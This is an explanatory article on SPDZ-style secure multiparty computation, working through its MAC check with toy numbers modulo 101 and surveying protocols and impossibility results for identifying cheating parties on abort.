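# Security with identifiable abort in SPDZ-style multiparty computation

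## How SPDZ detects cheating without naming the cheater

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs without showing one another those inputs. Andrew Yao introduced the idea in the 1980s, but practical use came decades later. *Extending the Security of SPDZ with Fairness* (Veldhuizen, Spini and colleagues, 2024) traces practical use to a system for agricultural auctions in Denmark and mentions financial benchmarking and genome computation among the later applications.

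SPDZ, named after the initials of its inventors Smart, Pastro, Damgård and Zakarias, is a family of multiparty computation protocols for parties who do not trust each other. Even if all the others cheat together, an honest party's input stays private and it will not accept a wrong result. However, a single cheater can make the computation fail, leaving honest parties with no result, and standard SPDZ gives them no way to find out who did it. Protocols with *identifiable abort* also guarantee that if the run fails, all honest parties agree on the identity of at least one cheater.

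SPDZ attaches one short check value to each secret as a whole, whereas an earlier design attached several to every party's piece of the secret. Using a single check value makes SPDZ faster and exposes a false number with near certainty, but it doesn't show which party's piece was false.

### Semi-honest and malicious parties

A party is any participant that runs the protocol, such as a company or a hospital. Cryptographers call a party corrupted when an attacker controls it, whether its owner chose to cheat or someone broke into its machines. Keller (2020), in *MP-SPDZ*, sorts the assumptions behind MPC protocols by how many parties the attacker may corrupt and how the corrupted parties behave.

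A semi-honest party follows every instruction but keeps whatever it sees, and may pool it with other corrupted parties to work out somebody's secret. A malicious party can deviate from the protocol in any way, such as by sending false numbers, sending different numbers to different parties, or falling silent. SPDZ assumes malicious parties and a dishonest majority, meaning that half or more of the parties, up to all but one, may be corrupt.

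That is the hardest combination, and protecting against it adds a lot of overhead. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), who benchmarked a range of MPC protocols, list high overhead among the obstacles that still limit adoption, especially where the protocol must withstand malicious parties. Much of SPDZ's design aims to keep that overhead low.

### Shares, tags and one global key

SPDZ does all its arithmetic in a finite field, in the simplest case the whole numbers modulo a prime *p*. Real systems use primes of 64 or 128 bits. With the toy prime 101, results wrap around at 101, so 121 becomes 20 and −1 becomes 100.

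The protocol hides a secret by splitting it into random-looking shares that add up to it. Suppose three parties hold the secret 20 as the shares 8, 50 and 63, which sum to 121, or 20 modulo 101. Parties 1 and 2 cannot work out the secret even if they pool their shares, because each possible secret from 0 to 100 matches exactly one value of party 3's share, and all these values are equally likely.

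Parties can add two secrets shared this way without sending any messages, because each party only has to add its own two shares. These shares are also easy to falsify. A party that adds 1 to its share adds 1 to the secret, and since every share looks random, no one can tell from the share alone that it was altered.

SPDZ therefore gives every secret a tag, also called a message authentication code or MAC. All tags use the same global key α, a random number that nobody knows because the parties hold it only as shares. The tag of a secret *z* is the product α*z*, which the parties also hold as shares. In the example, the key is 47, with shares 12, 30 and 5. The tag is 47 × 20 = 940, which is 31 modulo 101, with shares 40, 70 and 22. Each party thus holds a share of the key, a share of the secret and a share of the tag. Adding the tags of two secrets gives the tag of their sum.

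*Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* (Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, 2012) proposed this arrangement to replace an earlier one by Bendlin and others. In the older design, each party had a private key, and every share carried a tag under every party's key. With *n* parties, each of the *n* shares had *n* tags, so the work grew with *n*². Tagging the secret itself under a single shared key made the work grow in proportion to *n* instead.

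SPDZ lost some ability to identify cheaters when it gave up the older design's tags on individual shares. *Cheater Detection in SPDZ Multiparty Computation* (Spini and Fehr, 2016) notes that in the older design at least one honest party could identify a cheater, though the other honest parties might have no idea who it was. Damgård and his co-authors acknowledged in a footnote that SPDZ stops without identifying the cheater, and that they did not know how to add identification while keeping the complexity linear in *n*.

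### Two phases and the multiplication triple

SPDZ splits the work into a slow preprocessing phase and a fast online phase. The parties can run the preprocessing before they know their inputs, or even which function they will compute. This phase gives them shares of the key, shared random numbers with tags, and multiplication triples. A triple consists of three shared values *a*, *b* and *c* that nobody knows, where *a* and *b* are random and *c* = *ab*.

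The 2012 design produced this material with somewhat homomorphic encryption, which allows a limited amount of arithmetic on encrypted numbers. When Damgård and colleagues tested it with three parties on a local network, the preprocessing for one 64-bit multiplication took about 13 milliseconds and the multiplication itself took 0.05 milliseconds, both averaged over large batches. Later protocols in the family changed the preprocessing, which was the slow part. MASCOT uses oblivious transfer, in which the receiver gets one of two messages and the sender does not learn which, and produces triples up to a hundred times faster than the older public-key methods. Veldhuizen and co-authors note that MASCOT and several other successors share the online phase of SPDZ-2, the first revision of the protocol, so the same explanation of how cheating is detected in that phase applies to all of them.

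The online phase begins with the parties sharing their inputs. A party with input *x* takes an unused random number *r* from the stock, and the others send it their shares of *r*, so that it alone learns *r*. It then announces *x* − *r*, which reveals nothing about *x* because *r* is random and secret. The parties can now turn their shares of *r* into shares of *x*. One party adds *x* − *r* to its share, and every party adds *x* − *r* times its key share to its tag share.

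Multiplication is harder, since the product of two sums is not the sum of the products of shares. This is what the triples are for. To multiply the secrets *x* and *y*, the parties open two masked differences,

ε = *x* − *a* and δ = *y* − *b*.

To open a value means to add up its shares and show everyone the total. Here the totals look random because *a* and *b* are. Each party then computes its share of the product from

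*xy* = *c* + ε*b* + δ*a* + εδ.

The formula expands (*a* + ε)(*b* + δ), with *c* in place of *ab*. Once ε and δ are opened, the right-hand side involves only additions and multiplications by public numbers, which each party can do alone.

If *x* = 20 and *y* = 7, and the triple is *a* = 33, *b* = 90 and *c* = 41 (33 × 90 is 2970, or 41 modulo 101), the parties open ε = 88 and δ = 18. The four terms of the formula are 41, 42, 89 and 69, which sum to 241, or 39 modulo 101. This matches 20 × 7 = 140, which is also 39 modulo 101. The parties then discard the triple, because if they used it twice, the difference between two openings would reveal the difference between two secrets.

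A malicious party may have corrupted a triple during preprocessing, so that *c* does not equal *ab*. The parties test for this by sacrificing a second triple (*f*, *g*, *h*). They draw a random number *t*, open ρ = *ta* − *f* and σ = *b* − *g*, and check that *tc* − *h* − σ*f* − ρ*g* − σρ is zero. If *c* is off by Δ and *h* by Δ′, the result is *t*Δ − Δ′, and a cheater who had to choose both errors before seeing *t* can almost never make that zero. Keller observes that a failure here does not affect privacy, since the parties have used only random numbers unrelated to their inputs, so they lose only time. A failure after the parties start computing on their inputs can do more harm.

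### The MAC check, worked through modulo 101

The check uses two standard tools, commitments and broadcast. A commitment hides a value that its author can reveal later but cannot change. One way to make a commitment is to publish a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the value together with a random string, and to reveal both later. A broadcast channel delivers the same message to all parties. If the parties have only private links between pairs, they can imitate broadcast by sending their messages to everyone, then exchanging hashes of everything they received and stopping the run if the hashes differ.

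To open a value during a computation, each party sends its share to one designated party, whom Spini and Fehr call the king player, and the king sends back the total. The parties check the value later. In the 2012 version, they committed to their parts of the tags and then revealed the key. SPDZ-2 keeps the key hidden, and the version described below follows SPDZ-2.

Suppose the parties open the secret 20, and Party 2 sends 51 instead of its true share, 50. The shares now add up to 122, which is 21 modulo 101, so everyone receives 21. Each party then computes a check value, which is its tag share minus its key share times the opened number. For Party 1 that is 40 − 12 × 21 = −212, which is 91 modulo 101.

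| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the key | 12 | 30 | 5 | 47 |
| Share of the secret | 8 | 50 | 63 | 20 |
| Share of the tag | 40 | 70 | 22 | 31 |
| Share sent for opening | 8 | 51 | 63 | 21 |
| Check value | 91 | 46 | 18 | 54 |

The parties commit to their check values, open the commitments and add the values. If the opened number had been right, the values would have been 2, 76 and 23, which sum to 101, or 0 modulo 101. The actual sum is 54, so the check fails and the honest parties stop.

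It is no accident that 54 is −47 modulo 101. Call the true secret *z* and the error *e*, so that the parties opened *z* + *e*. The tag shares add up to α*z* and the key shares to α, so the check values add up to

α*z* − α(*z* + *e*) = −α*e*.

The secret and the individual shares have cancelled out, leaving only the key times the error. If Party 1 or Party 3 had added the 1 instead, the opened number would still have been 21 and the sum still 54. Each of the three check values would also have been the same, because a party computes its check value from the opened total and from key and tag shares that the false message did not change. The honest parties therefore cannot identify the cheater from the check values 91, 46 and 18.

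To pass the check, Party 2 would have to raise its check value by 47, the key times its error. It knows its own key share, 30, but the rest of the key is random to it, so it has one chance in 101 of guessing correctly. With a 64-bit prime, the chance is about one in 18 billion billion. Without the commitments, Party 2 could wait until the others had announced 91 and 18, and then announce 93. The sum would be 202, which is 0 modulo 101, and the false value 21 would be accepted.

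Looking at the shares does not help either, because only the king has seen them, and the king may be the cheater. If Party 1 is king, it can receive an honest 50 from Party 2 and still announce 21. When the check fails, Party 1 says that Party 2 sent 51, Party 2 says that it sent 50, and Party 3 cannot tell who is lying. A digital signature would settle which number Party 2 sent. It is a code attached to a message that only the holder of a secret signing key can produce and anyone can verify, so Party 2 could not deny a 51 that it had signed. But Party 3 would still not know whether 51 was the right share.

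Honest participants can be unsure who cheated only when there are at least three parties. Spini and Fehr note that with two parties, an honest party whose run has failed knows that the other one cheated.

An SPDZ computation opens two values for every multiplication, and checking each one separately would be slow. The parties instead wait until many values are open, jointly draw random coefficients, and run a single check on the weighted sum. Because they draw the coefficients only after the openings, a cheater cannot plan errors that cancel out. The single check is much faster, but if it fails, the honest parties do not learn which opening was false, as they would from separate checks, and they still do not learn who falsified it.

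### What a failed check gives away

Party 2, the cheater, can compute the key from the sum of the check values because it knows its own error. Everyone sees that the sum is 54, and anyone who also knows that the error was 1 can compute the key as −54 modulo 101, which is 47. For an error *e*, the key is minus the sum divided by *e*, modulo 101. In a batch check, Party 2 must also account for the random coefficient, which is public.

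A party that knows the key can forge tags. Suppose the others carried on with the same key, 47, and Party 2 wanted to raise a later value by 5. It would add 5 to its share and 5 × 47 = 235, or 33 modulo 101, to its check value. The sum would still be zero, and the honest parties would accept a false number. The parties must therefore never reuse the key after a failed check. *Security Fixes*, a list of repairs to MP-SPDZ, the framework described in Keller's paper, includes removing the key after such a failure. *Rushing at SPDZ* (Kyster, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a leak of the key through the MAC check was exploitable in two of three SPDZ implementations.

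Because the key is lost, sabotage does more damage than wasting one run. SPDZ-2 keeps the key secret so that the parties can use one stock of preprocessed material for several computations. Every triple and random number in that stock carries a tag under the key, so losing the key makes the remaining stock unusable, and the parties have to repeat the slow preprocessing phase.

### Where a party can spoil a run

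Spini and Fehr go through the online phase and find openings for a saboteur at input sharing, at multiplication and at output.

When a party shares its input *x*, the others can send it false shares of the mask *r*, which makes it hide its input with the wrong number. The input's owner can also cheat by sending different values of *x* − *r* to different parties. If it sends everyone the same value, no value counts as wrong at this stage, because each one corresponds to some possible input. SPDZ cannot tell whether a party's input is true, so a party can lie about its own data without making the run fail.

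During a multiplication, any party can send the king a false share of ε or δ, and the king can announce a false total or send different totals to different parties. If everyone works with ε + 1, the formula gives (*x* + 1)*y* instead of *xy*. In the example above, 20 × 7 becomes 21 × 7, and the parties hold shares of 46 instead of 39. Their tag shares are correct for 46, because they computed them with the same false ε, so no later check on the product would detect the error. The parties therefore have to check every value they open along the way, not just the final result.

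At output, a party can announce a false share of the result.

Veldhuizen and co-authors point out that a party can also cheat during the check itself. Suppose the parties open 20 correctly, so that the check values should be 2, 76 and 23, but Party 2 commits to 77 instead of 76. The sum is then 1, the check fails, and the honest parties reject a correct value. A failed check therefore proves only that some party deviated between the first opening and the last commitment, not that an opened value was false. Imitating broadcast with hashes also fails to identify the cheater. If Party 3 reports a hash that differs from the rest, Party 3 may be lying, or another party may have sent it a different message.

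A cheating party can also stop the run by going silent, but this is cruder and riskier than sending a false number. The usual model assumes that the attacker cannot delay messages between honest parties for long, so a party that stops answering everybody can be identified. A false number stops the run just as well without revealing who sent it.

### Why a party would want to

Some cheaters simply want the run to fail. Spini and Fehr mention a party that suspects it will not like the outcome, and a party that wants to sabotage the computation out of malice.

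A third motive is stronger, because the cheater can learn the correct result while the honest parties are left without one they can trust. Suppose that the 20 in the worked example is the final result. Party 2 adds 1 to its share and sends 51, so everyone sees 21. The check fails, and the honest parties know only that 21 is unreliable. Only Party 2 can subtract the 1 and recover the correct answer. It can also follow the protocol until the result is opened and then spoil the last check, as with the false 77. The honest parties have then seen the correct result but have no reason to believe it.

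Veldhuizen and colleagues give examples of what a cheater could gain by learning the output and withholding it from the other parties. In an auction, the cheater learns the highest bid while the other bidders learn nothing. In financial benchmarking, where firms compare confidential figures, only one firm learns the result. In contract signing, one side may end up with a signed and possibly enforceable contract that the other side does not have. When half or more of the parties may be corrupt, no protocol can prevent this in general, so the realistic aim is to penalize the cheater.

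In standard SPDZ, a cheater can take the result and make the run fail without penalty. Spini and Fehr argue that a party with any reason to stop the run therefore has little reason not to, and they expect such failures to be fairly common in real use. Their argument is based on incentives rather than a count of actual incidents, but the protocol's arithmetic supports the premise, since a party can cheat by altering one number and nothing identifies it afterwards. The honest parties cannot hold anyone to account or exclude anyone. If they try again with the same participants, the cheater can cheat again, perhaps with a different input chosen using the result of the first run.

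## What identifiable abort guarantees, and what has been proved impossible

Protocols that a cheater can stop give the honest parties different guarantees. In some, the honest parties may disagree about whether the run failed. In others, they learn the identity of a cheater. The strongest protocols prevent the attacker from stopping the run after seeing the result.

### From selective abort to guaranteed output

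The weakest guarantee in common use is *selective abort*. No honest party accepts a wrong result, but the attacker can let some honest parties receive the correct result while the rest receive nothing. Veldhuizen and colleagues place standard SPDZ in this category. Under *unanimous abort*, either every honest party gets its result or every honest party learns that the run failed. Cohen, Haitner and colleagues (2021) note in *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* that, if the parties have a broadcast channel, one extra round of broadcast is enough to move from selective to unanimous abort.

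If a protocol with *identifiable abort* aborts, all honest parties agree on the identity of a corrupted party. Agreement matters because an honest party that knows who cheated but can't convince the others may come under suspicion itself.

An attacker that controls several parties can choose which one is identified, and the rest stay in the group. *Complete identification* exposes every party that deviated from the protocol. *Identifying Cheaters without an Honest Majority* (Ishai, Ostrovsky and Seyalioglu, 2012) defines two guarantees for when parties pool their shares of a secret. In the weaker one, the honest parties agree on some of the cheaters. In the stronger one, each honest party learns exactly which parties altered their shares. Even the stronger guarantee does not identify a corrupted party that has so far followed the protocol and only passed on what it saw.

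Under *publicly identifiable abort*, even people who took no part in the computation can tell who cheated. *Fairness* and *guaranteed output* limit the attacker's power to stop the run. Fairness does not include identifiable abort, because a fair protocol doesn't have to name a cheater. Cohen and his co-authors define the combination of the two separately.

| Guarantee | When can the attacker stop the run? | What do honest parties learn from a failure? |
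|---|---|---|
| Selective abort | Even after seeing the result, and for some honest parties only | Each knows only that it has no result |
| Unanimous abort | Even after seeing the result | The run failed |
| Identifiable abort | Even after seeing the result | The name of at least one corrupted party |
| Complete identification | Even after seeing the result | The names of all parties that deviated |
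| Publicly identifiable abort | Even after seeing the result | A corrupted party's name, which outsiders can check |
| Fairness | Only before learning anything | The run failed |
| Guaranteed output | Never | There are no failures |

### The formal definition

Cryptographers define these guarantees exactly by imagining a trusted party that does the whole computation. Every party sends it an input, and corrupted parties may send whatever they like. The trusted party computes the function and gives the attacker the corrupted parties' results. The attacker then either lets the honest parties have their results or orders an abort, which sends them a failure notice instead. It can also abort earlier, before seeing any results. Cohen and his co-authors define fairness by removing the late abort, and guaranteed output by removing both aborts.

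*Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort* (Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas, 2014) defines identifiable abort using an imaginary setting with a trusted party. To order an abort, the attacker must send the trusted party (abort, *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is one of the parties. If *pᵢ* is corrupted, every honest party receives the output (abort, *pᵢ*). If *pᵢ* is honest, the trusted party ignores the order. A real protocol is secure with identifiable abort if an attacker can achieve against it only what it could also achieve in the imaginary setting.

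The attacker therefore cannot frame an honest party, and it cannot make a run fail without exposing at least one party it controls. It can still see the result before deciding whether to make the run fail.

### What a simulation proof shows

To prove that a protocol matches the imaginary arrangement, cryptographers construct a *simulator*, an algorithm that takes the attacker's place in the imaginary world. It sees only the inputs and results of the corrupted parties, and from these it must fake all the messages that the attacker would have received in the real protocol. Beimel, Omri and Orlov (2018) explain in *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness* that every real attacker needs a simulator whose output, taken together with the honest parties' outputs, looks the same as in the real world.

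In the multiplication example above, the parties opened ε = 88, which is the secret *x* = 20 minus the random number *a* = 33, modulo 101. A simulator that doesn't know *x* can announce a random number from 0 to 100 instead. Because *a* was random and secret, the real ε was equally likely to be any of these numbers, so nobody can tell the fake message from the real one. The real message therefore reveals nothing about *x*, since the attacker could have learned just as much from a random number it generated itself.

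The comparison includes the honest parties' outputs, and standard SPDZ does not provide identifiable abort because these outputs differ when a run fails. In the imaginary world, the honest parties always learn the name of a corrupted party, but in SPDZ they learn only that the run failed. A protocol that sometimes named an honest party would not provide identifiable abort either, because that never happens in the imaginary world.

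Proofs also differ in how much computing power they assume the attacker has. *Computational* security assumes that the attacker can't solve certain hard problems, such as forging a digital signature. *Information-theoretic* security holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, except for a tiny chance of a lucky guess. SPDZ's tags are information-theoretically secure because more computing power doesn't help a cheater guess a key that is random from the cheater's point of view.

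### Why a named cheater may already know the result

Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that protocols cannot, in general, be fair when half or more of the parties may be corrupted. If they could be, identifiable abort would be less necessary.

In the proof, two parties, A and B, toss a coin by exchanging messages. If one stops responding, the other must still output a bit, so at every point in the protocol each party has a fallback bit that it would output if the other stopped. Before the first message, the two fallback bits are independent, so they agree only by chance. By the end they should always agree, so some message must make agreement more likely, and a cheater can exploit that message.

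Suppose A wants B to output 0. A follows the protocol up to some round and works out its own fallback bit. If the bit is 0, A sends one more message, which moves B's fallback bit towards agreement with A's, and then quits. If the bit is 1, A quits at once. For a protocol with *r* rounds, Cleve lists 4*r* + 1 such attackers, one of which simply quits at the start. If honest parties always agree, the average bias of these attacks is at least 1/(8*r* + 2), so at least one attacker achieves that bias. With 100 rounds, that attacker can raise the chance of its preferred bit from 50% to about 50.12%. Reducing the bias to one in a million would take about 125,000 rounds. Better encryption wouldn't help, because the attacker only chooses when to quit.

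Cleve extends the result to larger groups by splitting the parties into two halves and treating each half as one party. The theorem implies that not every function has a fair protocol. If every function had one, two parties could use such a protocol to toss a coin. A party could stop the run only before learning anything, and the other would then toss its own coin.

The theorem does not apply to some functions. Cohen and his co-authors cite a protocol with guaranteed output for computing whether at least one party holds a 1, however many parties are corrupted. Beimel and his co-authors instead accept a small, adjustable amount of unfairness, and hide from the attacker the round in which the true result first appears. This can take many rounds. Their formula gives 655,360 when two of four parties are corrupted, each party has one input bit, and the error is one in ten.

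A general SPDZ-style protocol that tolerates a dishonest majority therefore cannot rule out a cheater who learns the result and then spoils the run, as in the earlier example of the false 77. Identifying the cheater afterwards can lead to a penalty or expulsion, but the cheater still knows the result.

### What a restart can leak

Once the honest parties identify a corrupted party, they can expel it and start again. If *t* parties are corrupted, at most *t* runs can fail. The 2014 paper by Ishai and colleagues describes this as full recovery in many applications. However, the attacker may have seen the result of each failed run, and the remaining corrupted parties can enter different inputs in the next run.

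Suppose Party 1 is honest and has a secret bid between 0 and 100, and the attacker controls the three other bidders. The computation reveals only whether Party 1's bid is the highest. In the first run, one accomplice bids 50 and the other two bid 0, so the attacker learns whether Party 1 bid more than 50. The attacker then makes the run abort, and one accomplice is identified and excluded. In the second run, an accomplice bids about 25 or 75, depending on the first answer, and in the third, the last accomplice narrows the range again. After three runs, at most 13 bids remain possible, compared with about 50 after a single run.

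Cohen and colleagues describe the privacy that remains after such restarts. An attacker controlling *t* parties learns no more than it could from *t* + 1 evaluations in which the honest inputs stay the same. How much that reveals depends on the function. If the parties commit to their inputs before the first run, the remaining corrupt parties can't change theirs. But the expelled party's input must still be dropped or replaced by a default value, and the difference between the two results may reveal something about the honest inputs.

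### Adding fairness to SPDZ

If fewer than half of the parties are corrupted, the parties can ensure that the attacker learns nothing from a failed run. Veldhuizen and colleagues do this in SPDZ by masking the result *y* with a random value *b*. The parties open *y* + *b* and run the usual MAC check on it. A cheater who makes this check fail has seen only *y* + *b*. If the check passes, the parties agree to continue and then reveal *b*, which is secret-shared so that a corrupted minority can neither open it alone nor stop the others from opening it.

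This is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a number as the value of a random polynomial at zero. With three parties, the polynomial is a straight line. Suppose *y* is 20 and *b* is 60, so the parties open 80. The line 60 + 17*x*, modulo 101, gives them the shares 77, 94 and 10. One share reveals nothing about *b*, but any two determine the line. If Party 2 withholds its 94, Parties 1 and 3 can still work out that *b* is 60 and the result is 20. If Party 2 sends a false share, they notice and ignore it, because all parties committed to their shares during preprocessing.

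Making the computation fair adds little running time. Veldhuizen and his co-authors tested the method on a small image-recognition network, with one party supplying the picture and another the trained model. With three parties, the online phase went from 35.76 to 35.77 seconds, and the preprocessing, which took almost six hours, grew by 0.12%. They calculated the figures for the fair version by adding the time for the new steps to that of a standard run, rather than by timing a complete fair run.

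The method gives up more in guarantees than in speed:

- Fairness needs at least three parties, with fewer than half corrupted. Otherwise the attacker can open *b* by itself, and the protocol is no better than standard SPDZ.
- The protocol does not provide identifiable abort. A party that spoils the check on the masked number gains nothing, but it still wrecks the run and stays anonymous.
- The security proof covers only a protocol that runs on its own. The proof for standard SPDZ also holds when other protocols run alongside it.

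Guaranteed output would be better than identifiable abort, but the paper cites a proof that no general protocol based on secret sharing can both guarantee output when a minority of parties are corrupted and stay secure with abort when all but one are corrupted.

### Why pairwise material can't settle an accusation

When a majority may be corrupted, identifiable abort is the realistic goal, and whether the parties can achieve it depends on their random material. Some of this material is pairwise, meaning each piece involves only two parties, as with the oblivious transfer that MASCOT uses to make triples. Pairwise material is enough for security with abort, even against an adversary with unlimited computing power.

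Ishai and colleagues proved in 2012 that no general protocol can provide information-theoretic security with identifiable abort from pairwise material when a majority of the parties may be corrupted. This holds for any pairwise material, even if a trusted dealer hands it out and the parties have a broadcast channel.

The difficulty arises when two parties accuse each other in front of a third. Suppose Party 2 holds the number 50 with a tag, and Party 1 holds the key (3, 10) for checking the tag. The correct tag is 3 × 50 + 10 = 160, which is 59 modulo 101. Party 2 announces 50 with the tag 60, and Party 1 objects and shows its key.

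Party 3 can see that the tag doesn't match the key, but can't tell who cheated. Either Party 2 falsified the tag, or the dealer gave Party 1 the key (3, 11), for which 60 is correct, and Party 1 is lying about it. The messages are the same in both cases. Giving Party 3 its own key for the same number doesn't help, because Party 2 can send Party 3 a good tag and Party 1 a bad one. A dealer's digital signature on the keys and tags would identify the cheater, but an attacker with unlimited computing power could forge it. The theorem applies beyond this example, to every way of using pairwise material, however many messages the parties exchange.

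A majority vote wouldn't help either. The same paper considers a trusted server that collects all the shares of a secret. If half of the parties are corrupted, they can make up consistent shares of a false secret. The server then receives two consistent groups of shares and can't tell which came from the honest parties. But it can tell each party who cheated, assuming that party is honest. With the paper's scheme, all honest parties get the same, correct list of cheaters, except with a tiny probability. Each share consists of 4*n* + 2 numbers for *n* parties, or 14 for three parties.

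### Material that links more parties

The dispute between Parties 1 and 2 is easy to settle if everyone can check the same object. In another scheme from the 2012 paper, a dealer hides a secret in a random polynomial of degree *n* + 1, gives the whole polynomial to Party 2, and gives every party one secret random point on it. To reveal the secret, Party 2 broadcasts the polynomial, and the others check it against their own points. A false polynomial can agree with the true one in at most *n* + 1 places, and Party 2 doesn't know where the other parties' points are, so in a large field the honest parties will almost certainly either all accept the polynomial or all reject it. If Party 1 objects but Party 3's point fits, Party 3 knows that Party 1 is lying.

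This material links all *n* parties, because their points lie on the same polynomial. In 2014, Ishai and colleagues proved that material correlated among all *n* parties is enough to compute any function with identifiable abort, even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Their proof uses a compiler, a general method for strengthening protocols designed for semi-honest parties.

*On Sufficient Oracles for Secure Computation with Identifiable Abort* (Simkin, Siniscalchi and Yakoubov, 2021) and *Constructing Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort* (Brandt, Maier and colleagues, 2020) then showed that material linking only *n* − 1 parties at a time can be enough. *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort via Vindicating Release* (Cohen, Doerner and colleagues) calls this surprising. Such material can't be enough for three parties, because *n* − 1 is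 then two and the 2012 theorem applies.

Brandt, Maier and their co-authors analyse such protocols with a graph in which an edge joins two parties when one publicly accuses the other of misbehaving. Honest parties never accuse each other, so every edge joins at least one corrupted party. If at least two parties are honest, any party with edges to all the others must be corrupted.

Brandt (2021) found in *Tight Setup Bounds for Identifiable Abort* that when only a tiny fraction of parties are honest, the number of parties an efficient protocol can support is severely limited. This is because the number of possible subgroups grows very fast as parties are added. Forty parties, for instance, contain about 138 billion subgroups of 20.

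The 2012 theorem restricts practical protocols less than it seems to, because real attackers have limited computing power. *Cheater Identification on a Budget*, by Baum, Melissaris and colleagues, adds signatures and commitments because pairwise tags alone can't identify a cheater. The theorem also assumes that oblivious transfer leaves no record, but parties that run a real oblivious transfer protocol can reveal their secret random choices after a failure.

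### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that messages arrive on time. The protocol in the 2014 paper runs in rounds, and every message arrives before the next round begins. On a real network, an honest party's message may be late, and the others can't tell a slow connection from a refusal to send. If they treat silence as cheating, they may expel an honest party. The blog post *On Identifiable Aborts* (2022) argues that nobody can attribute faults such as network partitions, where parts of a network lose contact with each other, so identification can't be fully automatic and has to be closely integrated with the application. The post is one practitioner's opinion, but it is right that the proofs don't cover network failures.

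The parties also need real broadcast. Cohen and colleagues note that identifiable abort is impossible in general without it. The hash-based imitation of broadcast described earlier isn't enough.

The proofs also assume that honest parties run the protocol exactly as written. If a bug makes an honest party's software send a wrong number, that party counts as corrupted in the proof, and the others may correctly name it as the source of the failure even though nobody meant to cheat. Similarly, a thief who copies Party 3's signing key can send false messages in its name, and the other parties will all agree that Party 3 cheated.

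## Naming the cheater by checking each party's committed share

The MAC check in standard SPDZ tests only a total, so it can't show which share was false. One family of protocols binds each party to its own share before the parties compute on their inputs. Suppose Party 2 in the example modulo 101 has published a commitment to its share, 50. If it then announces 51, it can't open the commitment to that number, so everyone knows it lied about its share.

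A large computation opens millions of values, though, and checking a commitment for every share of every value would slow down the online phase, which SPDZ is designed to keep fast. Spini and Fehr (2016) keep the fast MAC check and use commitments only as a last resort. In *Efficient Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort*, Orsini, Scholl and Baum (2016) instead attach to each share a signature that the parties can check with simple arithmetic.

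### Commitments left over from preprocessing

Spini and Fehr don't have to create new commitments, because the preprocessing phase in the 2012 version of SPDZ already produces a public encryption of every party's shares, including its shares of the tags and of the key. To encrypt a number, a party combines it with a random string that it keeps secret. It can later open the encryption by revealing the number and the string. The others then encrypt the number again with that string and compare the result with the published encryption. A party can't open an encryption of 50 as 51, because no random string makes an encryption of 51 match it.

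The encryptions also commit each party to shares it computes later. In the multiplication example, the parties opened ε = *x* − *a* = 88. Suppose their shares of *a* are 70, 15 and 49. Party 2's share of *x* is 50, so its share of ε is 50 − 15 = 35. Anyone can compute an encryption of 35 from the published encryptions of 50 and 15, and Party 2 can combine the two random strings it used for them in the same way. It can therefore prove that 35 is its correct share of ε without revealing 50 or 15. Every share a party sends in the online phase is a combination of this kind, so the original encryptions commit the party to it.

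### Why the king and a sender can accuse each other

Checking the commitments only after the MAC check fails doesn't work. Spini and Fehr explain that commitments can't settle the dispute described earlier, in which the king and a sender disagree about which share the sender sent.

Suppose Party 1 is king and says Party 2 sent 36 as its share of ε. Party 2 says it sent 35, and opens its commitment to prove that 35 is correct. But the commitment proves only what Party 2 should have sent. Party 1 may have invented the 36, or Party 2 may have sent 36 and then claimed to have sent 35.

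Spini and Fehr leave the dispute unresolved and have the parties repeat part of the computation with a different king, an idea called *dispute control*. Having every party broadcast its shares from the start would avoid the dispute but require far more communication. Signing every message would also help, but it would add cryptographic work throughout the online phase.

### Checking one block at a time

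Cryptographers describe a computation as a circuit, a list of additions and multiplications called gates. The *n* parties divide a circuit of |*C*| gates into *n* consecutive blocks of about |*C*|/*n* gates each. For example, three parties would divide three million gates into three blocks of a million.

The parties also keep a public list of suspects, which is empty at first. For each block, they choose a king who is not on the list and compute as in standard SPDZ. At the end of the block, they check all the values that the king announced:

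1. The parties jointly draw a random number *e* and combine the opened values *z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃ and so on into the single value *ez*₁ + *e*²*z*₂ + *e*³*z*₃ and so on. Each party combines its shares in the same way.
2. Each party broadcasts its share of the combined value. The king compares these with the shares it received during the block, and accuses any party whose numbers don't match. If the king accuses nobody, the other parties add up the broadcast shares and compare the sum with the totals that the king sent them. Any party that finds a difference accuses the king.
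3. If nobody has accused anybody, the parties run a MAC check on the combined value.

Combining the values in step 1 almost never hides an error. The combined error is a polynomial in *e*, and if the parties opened *t* values, that polynomial is zero for at most *t* choices of *e*. For a block with a million multiplications, the parties open two million values. With a 64-bit prime, the chance that the errors cancel is at most about one in nine trillion.

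In the earlier example, the failed MAC check produced the sum 54, from which Party 2 could compute the key. Standard SPDZ stops after a failed check, but Spini and Fehr's protocol continues to find the cheater, so the key has to stay secret. In step 3, the parties therefore multiply the sum by a secret random number before they open it. If that number is 20, they see 70, which is 54 × 20 modulo 101. Because 70 is not zero, the check has failed, but nobody can compute the key from 70 without knowing the secret 20. At most, the attacker learns that one guess at the key was wrong. A run has at most 2*n* such checks, so with three parties the attacker gets at most six guesses.

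The block check has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What the check found | What the parties do next |
|---|---|---|
| Success | No accusations, and the MAC check passes | Go on to the next block |
| Fail with conflict | The king and at least one other party contradict each other | Add them to the suspects and repeat the block with a new king |
| Fail with agreement | No accusations, but the MAC check fails | Open the commitments, name the cheater and stop |

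Suppose Party 2 sends the king 36 instead of 35 and, for simplicity, that the parties are checking only ε. If Party 2 also broadcasts 36 in step 2, the king has no reason to complain and all the totals match, but the MAC check fails. The parties then open their commitments, and Party 2 can't open its commitment to 36. Because it broadcast the number, it can't claim to have sent something else, and all honest parties name it. If Party 2 instead broadcasts 35, the king accuses it, and both become suspects.

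Step 2 must come before the parties open commitments, because they can compute the commitments to later shares only if they all used the same values of ε and δ. A corrupted king could have told Party 2 that ε is 88 and Party 3 that it is 89. Step 2 exposes such differences, so the parties agree on which numbers the commitments should contain before opening them.

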